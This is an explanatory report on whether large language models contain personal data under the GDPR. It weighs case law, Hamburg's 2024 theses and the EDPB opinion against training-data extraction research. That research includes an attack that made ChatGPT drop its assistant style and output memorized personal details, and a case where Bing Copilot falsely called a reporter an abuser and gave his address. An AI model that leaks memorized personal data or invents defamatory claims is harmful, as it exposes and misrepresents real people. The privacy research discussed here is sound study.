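# Do large language models store personal data under the GDPR?

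## What does the law count as personal data, and what has been extracted from language models?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on handling information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and it also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time. Developers train them on large collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. Those collections contain contact details, forum posts and news reports about people who had no dealings with the developer.

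Few people dispute that the GDPR covers collecting such text and training on it, but they disagree about the trained model. If the model contains personal data, keeping it on a server, copying it or publishing it for download counts as "processing" under the GDPR. Whoever decides to do these things is a controller, responsible for their lawfulness, and the people whose data it contains (data subjects) can claim rights over the model itself. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR applies only to what goes into it and what comes out. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view in July 2024 that models contain no personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* argues that a model trained on personal data does contain it, because the model memorizes some of it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's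 data protection authorities agree common interpretations of the GDPR, said in December 2024 that the answer depends on how likely it is that personal data will be extracted from the model. All three positions rest on a legal test older than these models and on experiments that began in 2020.

### The legal test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board released for public consultation in July 2026, split this definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not cover it.

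"Relating to" is a broad term. Information relates to someone by its content when it describes them, as a medical record does. It relates to them by purpose when it is used to evaluate or influence them. For example, the value of a house becomes information about its owner once a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. Information relates to someone by effect when its use can lead to them being treated differently. The EDPB's example is taxi location data, which a firm may collect to plan routes but which also shows when a driver takes a break.

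The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what the GDPR means, took this broad line in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that his answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and reasoning, were used to assess him and could affect his career. It held that the examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data. A less prominent remark in the guidelines may matter more for language models. Information can relate to a person even if the link appears only after processing, as when a technique recovers facts about one individual from group statistics.

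The harder question is whether a person is identifiable. Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The leading case is *Breyer* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor. German federal websites logged visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to connections. The website operators could not identify visitors from these addresses alone, but the providers could, and German law gave the operators a way to obtain that information, for instance after a cyberattack. The EU's Court of Justice held that the addresses could therefore be personal data for the operators. It said that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if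 the law forbids it or it takes disproportionate effort.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that the EU's anti-fraud office issued about a Greek researcher. It did not name her, but it mentioned her father's job at the university and the size of the grant. A lower court had asked whether an ordinary reader could work out who she was. The CJEU held that a press release is meant for journalists, including investigative ones, so their skills are also relevant to whether she could be identified.

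*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The Board replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to a consulting firm. The court confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, if the second has no realistic way to undo the coding. The Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because the court judged that duty from the Board's position when it collected the data.

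The answer may therefore differ between a company that keeps a model on its own servers and one that offers the parameters for download. Offering the parameters is closer to publishing the press release, since anyone may study the file, including researchers with specialist skills. The EDPB adds that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the holder as well.

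For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. The EDPB reads this strictly. It says that those who might attempt identification can include rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, and it cautions against relying on their lack of motive. A contractual ban, such as a licence term on a downloadable model, does not count as a legal prohibition. Identification also tends to become more likely as techniques improve, so anonymous data can become personal data later. A dataset is anonymous only if identification is unlikely for everybody in it. If a few people remain identifiable, the whole set falls under the GDPR unless the holder treats the parts separately. If a model counts as a dataset in this sense, being able to extract data about a handful of people would be enough to bring the whole model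 under the GDPR.

### Why models reproduce some of their training text

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, fragments that are often parts of words, and gives each a number. The model takes a run of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

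Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the collection. No step saves a copy of a document. But Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorize what follows every passage. In practice, a model learns general patterns and also memorizes some passages word for word.

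Which passages a model memorizes is partly predictable. Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the best-known studies, reviews the evidence for lawyers in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). Larger models memorize more, and text that recurs often in the training data is more likely to be memorized. Prompting with a long stretch of the original context recovers more than prompting with a short one, so a model may have memorized more than a casual test shows. Models trained on other data, used as a control, did not reproduce more of the test text as they grew, which is evidence against lucky guessing as the explanation for the size effect.

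Repetition predicts extraction less reliably for personal data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that, in models given further training on a specialised dataset, how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether it could be extracted. A person mentioned only once therefore cannot be assumed to be safe from extraction. Extraction rates also differed markedly across seven languages.

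### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of training data extraction on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 200,000 texts with each of three sampling methods and ranked every batch by six measures meant to pick out memorized passages. Under one measure, a text was suspected of being memorized if the model predicted it with high confidence but an ordinary compression program could not shrink it much. This is a form of membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

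The team took 1,800 candidates from the top of the rankings, searched the web for each, and had OpenAI check them against the original data. Of these, 604 were memorized. Forty-six, not counting news text, contained individuals' names, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. All of this information was already public. Because the candidates were a selection, the one-in-three rate does not describe GPT-2's ordinary output. But some of the recovered strings had appeared in only one training document.

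Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the checking in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Their distinction between "discoverable" and "extractable" memorization matters for Recital 26. A training passage is discoverable if the model completes it when given its true beginning, and extractable if an attacker without the training set can get it out. The team had nine open models produce a billion tokens each and counted verbatim matches of at least 50 tokens with the training data. Roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the output was memorized, and each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million distinct passages. For GPT-Neo 6B, about 35 per cent of a sample of discoverable passages were also extracted without help from the training set.

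ChatGPT, then running on the model gpt-3.5-turbo, looked far safer at first, because only 0.02 per cent of its output matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The team then found a type of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and continue raw text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages with 200 dollars' worth of queries. They checked 15,000 of the attack's outputs and found memorized personal details in 16.9 per cent of them, relating to dozens of people. The attack was specific to that model, and the team gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing.

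In a follow-up test, Nasr and colleagues gave the chat model the beginnings of passages it was known to have memorized, and it completed only 3.5 per cent of them. A related model with less conversational training completed 75 per cent. Training the model to behave as an assistant had mostly hidden the memorized text. They also state that for GPT-Neo 6B to output nearly a gigabyte of training text, the information must be stored somewhere in its weights, where they estimate it takes up about a tenth of the capacity.

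### Personal data in newer measurements

Most extraction studies count any text that a model reproduces verbatim, and much of it is licences and website boilerplate. A few studies from 2026 count personal details directly. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training data and prompted models with the text that preceded each one. The open model Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and a version with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7 per cent.

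The largest recent count comes from Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (PII stands for personally identifiable information). They took 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers from a public web collection, and gave seven open models the 200 tokens that came before each one. The table gives exact matches for three of the seven models, with shares calculated from the counts.

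| Model | Email addresses | Twitter handles | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 (15.5%) | 1,020 (11.3%) | 495 (16.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 (7.0%) | 548 (6.1%) | 388 (12.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 (7.0%) | 591 (6.6%) | 285 (9.5%) |

The developers of GPT-J, an older model, trained it on this collection. Meta and Alibaba have not confirmed that they trained Llama and Qwen on it. The team also translated the prompts into four other languages, and the attack often still worked. Italian prompts, for example, extracted 501 handles from Llama 3.2 3B. Paraphrasing the prompts in English hindered the attack much more, reducing the number of handles and email addresses extracted to between a quarter and a third of the original.

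That sensitivity to wording weakens the result as evidence of a realistic threat. Somebody who has the exact 200 tokens that precede an email address probably already has the web page that contains it. The experiment does support the narrower claim that the model contains the information, provided that the model did not guess it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that it often did. If a prompt contains a woman's name and her employer's web domain, a model can assemble her email address from the usual pattern without ever having seen it. They therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt gave away:

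$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

Here $s$ is the personal detail, $p$ is the prompt, and LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string they share. A value of 1 means the whole answer is already in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. When prompts had little overlap, the model recovered almost nothing. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

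This is the best counter-evidence so far, but it does not refute the other results. Anyone who quotes a leak rate should say whether the study controlled for such hints. The three models are older and leaked little, so they are weak evidence about models that reproduce a tenth of the phone numbers tested. The paraphrase result of Nazare and colleagues is also evidence against guessing. Their paraphrases kept the general meaning and changed the wording, so if the models had been guessing from names, they should still have produced most of the hits. Naming conventions also cannot explain the long, high-entropy strings extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

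Contact details are only a small part of what the GDPR protects. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) proposes treating as personal data any link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover by querying the model, such as a name, "residence" and a town. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) applied this idea to eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most of the models gave clearly more consistent answers about the famous people. The researchers then let 303 EU residents query GPT-4o about themselves. The model was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of 50 traits, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

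Guessing is a plausible alternative explanation for these results. A name alone suggests a person's gender and native language, and in much of Europe it is a fair clue to eye colour. The method also showed the model the first two letters of the correct answer among decoys. On traits that are hard to guess from a name, such as net worth or medical conditions, the models did badly even for celebrities. For ordinary people, then, the study is better evidence of what a chatbot will say about them than of what its parameters store.

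None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Open models of a few billion parameters have reproduced some people's contact details when given the right context. There is less evidence about large commercial models, partly because outsiders cannot see the training data and partly because assistant training can hide memorized text from the standard test, as the ChatGPT experiment showed.

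### What the numbers can prove in a legal argument

Technical studies and the law differ slightly in what they count as personal data. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) notes that automatic detectors can find phone numbers but cannot distinguish a person's number from a business's, which is not personal data. Outputs about a person can also be false, or mix up two people with the same name. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a confessed child abuser and gave his phone number and home address. The crimes came from trials he had covered. The output plainly concerns an identifiable person, but because Copilot combines a model with web search, it does not show what the model alone contained.

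Carlini's essay describes how lawyers have misread extraction papers in American copyright cases. Some cited the GPT-2 study as proof that a model memorizes only about 600 passages out of billions, but the team checked only 1,800 passages by hand and confirmed about 600 of them. A defence filing compared 109 copied pictures with the 175 million that an image model had generated. Carlini replies that the filing should have compared them with the 350,000 training images tested, because the experiment generated 500 pictures for each one. Two courts read the papers more carefully. One, in a case about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, was not persuaded by a general finding about memorization when the plaintiffs could not get their own code out of the product. The other refused to let the image site DeviantArt use the low count to defeat a claim at an early stage.

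Carlini stresses that the papers test the worst case and report lower bounds because they are meant to show that private data can leak. This makes them more relevant to data protection law than to copyright, but it does not settle the GDPR question. A lower bound can show that some personal data is recoverable, but never that a model contains none. An attack that a dozen specialists took months to devise is not automatically a means reasonably likely to be used, though it is more likely to qualify once they have published it and the queries cost 200 dollars.

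The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch thinks the existing evidence is enough to classify general-purpose models as personal data. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a 2025 submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Pesch concedes that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, and that the total amount of extractable personal data is unknown. But Pesch writes that researchers have recovered personal data from every relevant pre-trained model and continue to do so, which makes it likely that at least some people can be identified. The step from identifying some people to classifying the whole model as personal data works if a model can contain records about people at all, which the Hamburg commissioner denied.

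## Why did Hamburg's regulator say that language models store no personal data, and does the argument hold?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) put forward three theses in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper of 15 July 2024. The first is that storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model holds no personal data. The second is that people therefore cannot direct their rights of access, correction or erasure at the model itself, only at the inputs and outputs of a service built on it. The third is that developers who train on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but their failure to do so does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

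The theses depend on a distinction between an AI model and an AI system. ChatGPT is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-4o, with a user interface and filters, and it may add search results to a prompt. HmbBfDI accepts that the system processes personal data whenever such data appears in a prompt or an answer, and its claim that no personal data is stored applies only to the trained model.

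The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar view in October 2023. As HmbBfDI summarises the Danish guidance, a model is merely the result of processing personal data and resembles a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. The lawyer Flemming Moos reached the same conclusion as Hamburg at almost the same time (*Personenbezug von Large Language Models*, 2024).

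### The argument from tokens

The Hamburg paper uses the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") as an example. Software splits it into eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. None of them is specific to Mia Müller. "M" and "ogen" also occur in the question "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?", and "gel" can begin "gelogen" or "gelb" (yellow).

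During training, the model learns how tokens relate to one another. After "Mü", for example, "ller" (making "Müller") is more likely in some contexts than "he" (making "Mühe", or effort). HmbBfDI treats this as a pattern in the German language rather than information about any particular Mia Müller. The model represents such relations as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that position the tokens relative to each other. According to the paper, this conversion removes references to specific people, and whatever the model later writes is newly created text.

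For its legal argument, HmbBfDI compares tokens and embeddings with things that the CJEU has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers, a legal memo about a residence application, vehicle identification numbers and the code that records a web user's consent to advertising. In HmbBfDI's reading, all of these point to a particular person or to an object that belongs to one. It argues that tokens and embeddings do not, so the information in a model does not "relate" to anyone. It concludes that the means available for identifying people are therefore irrelevant.

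If this conclusion were right, no extraction experiment could show that a model contains personal data, however easy and reliable extraction became.

### Can meaningless parts add up to personal data?

Single tokens lack personal content, and none of the critics dispute this, but they object that it proves nothing about the model as a whole. David Rosenthal, a Swiss data protection lawyer, gives the example of a scanned CV in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). The image file contains only numbers for pixels, and nobody could learn anything about the applicant from a single number, but the file is still personal data. Henrik Nolte, Michèle Finck and Kristof Meding make the same comparison in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, and add that the GDPR applies regardless of how someone encodes the information.

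In a footnote on encryption, HmbBfDI answers this kind of comparison by pointing out that a key turns an encrypted text back into exactly one original, whereas no key restores the training data from a model. That is true of the training data as a whole. Rosenthal estimates that GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes after training on about 45 terabytes of text, a reduction by a factor of 128, and agrees that most details are lost. But the GDPR protects "any information" about a person, so losing most of the data is no defence if the model has kept even one person's phone number.

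A more recent defence of Hamburg's position comes from an American think tank. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) argues that parameters encode probability distributions over sequences of tokens, which are unlike the rows of a database. The description is accurate, but a probability distribution can be so concentrated that it works much like a record. Take a ten-digit phone number, and suppose that each digit is one token. A model with no information about the number can do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.1, so the correct number has a probability of one in ten billion. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 will produce the whole number about 90 per cent of the time:

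$$0.1^{10}=10^{-10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$$

The Hamburg paper also makes the model sound simpler than it is. Its example is about pairs of tokens, such as "Mü" and "ller", but a language model calculates each probability from all the text that came before. Any information about Mia Müller would lie in a difference like the one between

$$P(\text{gelogen}\mid\text{Mia Müller hat})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{gelogen}\mid\text{Eva Müller hat})$$

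If the first were much higher because of what the model had read about Mia, the parameters would distinguish between the two women even though their surnames consist of the same tokens. Rosenthal notes that embeddings are only one part of the network, which also stores information in its many other layers and in the attention mechanism, the part that relates words across a passage.

Mia Müller is too common a name for the sentence to identify anyone, but a rare name can identify a person, and so can a common name in a context that shows who is meant. Rosenthal notes that there is also an American oncologist called Donald Trump, yet people who ask for Trump's birthday take the answer to be about the politician. GPT-4o reliably gave that date when Rosenthal queried the model directly rather than through ChatGPT, so the information cannot have come from a search engine or another component of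 the system.

Experiments that alter a model's parameters give more direct evidence. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J 6B so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". An unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump". They conclude that models store personal data and that it can be edited. The partial failure also gives Hamburg's argument some support, since it shows that there was no single entry to overwrite, but a model that spreads information over many parameters still stores it.

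Hamburg's regulator argues in its paper that nobody can make targeted changes to a model's parameters without endangering the model as a whole. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the chatbot kept talking about the bridge. The example is awkward for the regulator, because the researchers had first found something inside the model that represented one particular bridge.

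### Does information have to work like an identifier?

HmbBfDI also reads the case law too narrowly. It looks for something in the model that works like an IP address or a vehicle number, but an identifier is only one kind of personal data. The exam answers in *Nowak* were personal data, though nobody could have used them as an identification number. Rosenthal adds that Article 4(1) mentions identifiers as only one way of linking information to a person.

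The Danish comparison of a model to a statistical report has a similar gap. A table of average incomes gives every reader the same figures, but Nolte and colleagues reply that a model will respond to a person's name with information about that person. Even group statistics can relate to individuals once a technique recovers facts about them, so the analogy only works for a model that resists such recovery. Checking whether a model does requires the extraction tests that Hamburg considers irrelevant.

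Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had argued against this view in 2018, saying that some models could count as personal data because attacks can reveal the people in their training sets. Nolte and colleagues borrow their comparison with pseudonymised data, which identifies people only when combined with additional information. The comparison fits language models fairly well, since a prompt can be that additional information. It also raises again the question of how likely anyone is to use such a prompt.

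### The fallback: extraction is too hard and perhaps illegal

HmbBfDI also addresses the view that the means of extraction matter. It concedes that attacks sometimes make fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense. It argues that a match may be coincidence, that effective attacks require expertise an average user lacks, and that confirming a result requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Getting around a developer's safeguards could also be an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes unauthorised access to specially protected data. Under *Breyer*, illegality or disproportionate effort would be enough to disregard extraction.

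In a footnote, HmbBfDI says that the 200 dollars Nasr and colleagues spent on their ChatGPT attack covers only the 25 million queries. The sum leaves out the researchers' expertise, time and pay, as well as the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

That is a fair account of the resources the experiment needed, but a less convincing estimate of what the next person would need, because repeating a published method takes much less work than inventing one. The researchers used the nine-terabyte comparison to prove memorization at scale, but somebody who extracts one phone number can check it by calling. HmbBfDI is more convincing when it says that developers respond to attacks with better safeguards, which is why Nasr and colleagues warned OpenAI before publishing.

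The restriction to fine-tuned models does not fit the evidence. GPT-2 and GPT-J reproduced personal data without any fine-tuning, and ChatGPT's assistant training mostly hid memorized text. Pesch argues that current research already disproves general claims that extraction is especially unlikely or difficult, and that these claims also ignore future methods. Pesch writes that chatbot users can already extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is...". Rosenthal likewise says that nobody needs a privacy attack to get Donald Trump's birthday. The disproportionate-effort argument is therefore weakest for well-known people and stronger for someone who appears on a single obscure web page.

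In its points about effort and illegality, HmbBfDI also assumes that the model is behind a company's defences. When a developer offers the parameters for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run as many queries as they like. No provider can block them or repair the copies they already have. Section 202a is also hard to apply to someone who examines a file its publisher gave them, since they do not have to break through any access protection. A licence may forbid extraction, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines says that memorized data in downloadable models "is now on the public record".

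Even for a closed model, the fallback argument does not account for the developer. Recital 26 counts the controller's means as well as those of outsiders. A developer that has kept its training data can run extraction tests on its own model and compare the results with that data, without breaking into any system. The strongest practical obstacle HmbBfDI raises, lack of access to the training data, therefore does not apply to that developer.

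### Does an output have to be true, or verified?

Personal data does not have to be accurate, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Nolte and colleagues use this point against the emphasis Hamburg's regulator places on outputs being probabilistic. A chatbot's false statement about an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone checks it against a training set, and the regulator also applies the GDPR to such outputs.

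But a false or unverified output is weak evidence of what the model contains. Rosenthal imagines a program that combines random names with random birthdays. If readers believe that the results describe real people, the program produces personal data, although it contains none. On this narrower point, HmbBfDI is right to demand more evidence than a plausible answer to show that a model contains personal data.

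Rosenthal proposes a test that does not need the training data. The tester rewords a question and repeats it at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. If the answer stays the same, the model probably contains a strong association. GPT-4o's answer stayed the same for Donald Trump's birthday. For the privacy activist Max Schrems, it gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three temperatures, and 11 October when Rosenthal reworded the question. The model seemed to contain the month and year but guess the day. Yet when the question used his full first name, "Maximilian", it gave 11 October with fairly high probability.

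The test is useful but can produce both false positives and false negatives. A stable answer may be a good guess from the name alone. An unstable answer may only mean that the prompt was wrong, as the two forms of Schrems's name suggest. The test is better at showing that a model contains a particular fact than at showing that it doesn't.

### Positions between Hamburg and its critics

Rosenthal rejects Hamburg's general "no" and argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. A prompt is one of the means of identification under Recital 26, so if the people using a model are not reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring out personal data, the model contains none for them. This would be true for a company that only uses a model to summarise its own documents, but not for OpenAI, which must expect the public to ask ChatGPT about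 well-known people.

This fits with the CJEU's view that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The approach is weak because it relies on what users are interested in. Rosenthal thinks a chatbot provider need not expect questions about private individuals until they occur. But people have long typed their own names and their neighbours' names into search engines, and there is little reason to think they treat chatbots differently. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB also cautions against relying on a lack of motive. And the approach is of little use to a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because the developer cannot know who will prompt the model or why.

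Rosenthal also thinks that whether the GDPR applies to a model is basically the wrong question, because the law puts duties on people and organisations, not objects. Moerel and Storm (2024) likewise use the subtitle of *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?* to call the title's question the wrong one.

Desfontaines, by contrast, sees no realistic circumstances in which a model trained on the web is anonymous. Developers cannot filter out all personal data, because the same words may describe a real person or a character in a story. Models seem to need some memorization to write plausible language. Since users can phrase a request in countless ways, no filter reliably keeps the data out of a model's output. Desfontaines also rejects the claim that personal data in a model is too obscured to count. If it played no part, developers could remove it from the training data without making the model worse,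 but research suggests they cannot.

That is a good argument that web-trained models contain personal data in a technical sense, but it gives too little attention to the legal test, which depends on how likely identification is. Pesch accepts that a model could be anonymous despite some extractable data if identification were unlikely enough, but does not think publicly available general-purpose models meet that condition.

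### Hamburg's defence and what became of it

Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, defended the theses in a September 2024 journal editorial, *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*. He presented them as a clarification of who is responsible for what, and argued that data protection should apply where it works best, at the training stage and at the output. He added that the approach leads to workable results, and that his office had published a discussion paper knowing that others might refute it.

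The practical argument has some merit. If every copy of a model is personal data, anyone who stores one needs a legal basis and may have to answer requests that nobody knows how to fulfil. But this is a reason to change the law or apply it flexibly, not evidence of what the parameters contain. Nolte and colleagues make this objection, and Rosenthal quotes the Swiss lawyer David Vasella's suspicion that the authority reasoned backwards from the result, perhaps because it feared a de facto ban on language models.

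Hamburg no longer applies the theses as its standard. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the office's annual activity report, says that the EDPB's opinion of December 2024 replaces them. It does not say that they were wrong, and it credits them with starting the European debate. Pesch, however, cites two independent but unnamed sources who say that the authority explicitly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

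The office's recent cases are consistent with a change of approach. When it examined LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's public administration, it checked whether filters and instructions to the model sufficiently limited the risk of extraction. When it reviewed a police video system, it considered whether anyone could recover the training footage from the model. The Fraunhofer institute that develops the software answered that the model holds only abstract parameters and that recovery is practically impossible. The first claim is in line with the 2024 paper's argument, which would not have required the second.

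The original view still has supporters. Germany's federal data protection commissioner held a consultation in summer 2025. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. One sixth held that language models are always anonymous, and one sixth that they never are. The other two thirds wanted a case-by-case assessment. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are not a survey of expert opinion.

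### What copyright courts have said about parameters

Two courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model's parameters contain copies of protected works. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, which involved the society that manages rights for Germany's songwriters, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the parameters themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics, and that storing them as probabilities made no difference.

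A week earlier, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image model Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures and that Stability had imported it into the United Kingdom. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because its parameters did not store or reproduce the pictures, even though Stability had used copies of them in training. Both were first-instance decisions, and the English judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

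The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had outputs that matched particular lyrics, while Getty dropped its claims about the model's outputs during the English trial. Neither court interpreted the GDPR, and the English court does not apply EU law. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons nevertheless expects the view that models store data to have far-reaching consequences outside copyright. The Munich reasoning undercuts Hamburg's claim that a model which works with probabilities cannot store anything it was trained on.

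Copyright protects how an author expresses something, whereas data protection law covers facts about people in any wording. A model can therefore reproduce a song without containing personal data, or contain someone's date of birth without having copied a protected sentence.

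## When does the European Data Protection Board accept that a model is anonymous?

On 4 September 2024, seven weeks after Hamburg published its theses, Ireland's supervisory authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models and said that the national authorities had no common position. It first asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR's definition of personal data, as Hamburg had claimed of language models. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December.

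The European Data Protection Board accepts that some models trained on personal data can be anonymous. Its opinion words this clumsily, saying that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", which could also mean that none of them ever are. But in the next sentence the Board tells supervisory authorities to decide case by case.

The EDPB wrote the opinion for the supervisory authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate. The opinion is not legislation and does not rule on any particular model, and a court may read the GDPR differently.

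### Information "absorbed" in the parameters

The EDPB describes models much as Hamburg did, accepting that they usually contain no records that someone could isolate or link, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters and may be extractable. Information can relate to a person even if it is encoded in a way that hides the link and only software can reveal it. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, reads this passage as a departure from Hamburg's position.

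Under the Board's test, a model is not anonymous if someone can obtain personal data about people in the training set by means reasonably likely to be used. Extraction experiments, which the Hamburg data protection authority considered legally irrelevant, are therefore central evidence.

### The two halves of the test

The EDPB accepts that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every data subject, not just on average. The first is the likelihood that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. The second is the likelihood that someone will obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

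The board combined this test with older criteria. In 2014 its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, advised asking whether anyone could single out a person in a dataset, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. If none of these was possible, the data could count as anonymous. Otherwise the holder had to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly. Stalla-Bourdillon stresses that this evaluation is an alternative to meeting the three criteria, so data that fails one of them can still be anonymous. The EDPB expects AI models to need the thorough evaluation, which makes sense because they are built to make inferences.

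In that evaluation, authorities look at the objective factors from Recital 26:

- the training data, the model and the training method, including how unusual and how precise the records are
- who can use the model, and under what restrictions
- what additional information an attacker could have, and what it would cost in time and money to get it
- the technology available now and how it is developing

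The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for public and internal models. An unknown number of people can attack a public model by unknown methods, whereas only employees can use an internal one. The EDPB does not exempt internal models, because the developer's own means of identifying people also count and the model could leak.

Output filters help with only one half of the test. The EDPB says such measures may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without affecting direct extraction. A filter that blocks phone numbers, for example, is separate from the parameters, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

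A provider's controls have gaps even against queries. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that attackers can get round a limit on queries by using many accounts. They can also keep the answers and analyse them later with a better method, after the provider has withdrawn the service.

### What a developer has to show

A developer that claims its model is anonymous must provide evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities ask how the developer chose its sources and whether it filtered out or pseudonymised personal data. They should also examine the training method, since techniques such as regularisation discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely. The board gives particular weight to privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the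 model, but it treats no measure as decisive by itself.

The attack tests come next. They include attempts to make the model repeat training text, to find out whether a person's data was in the training set, and to reconstruct that data. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried.

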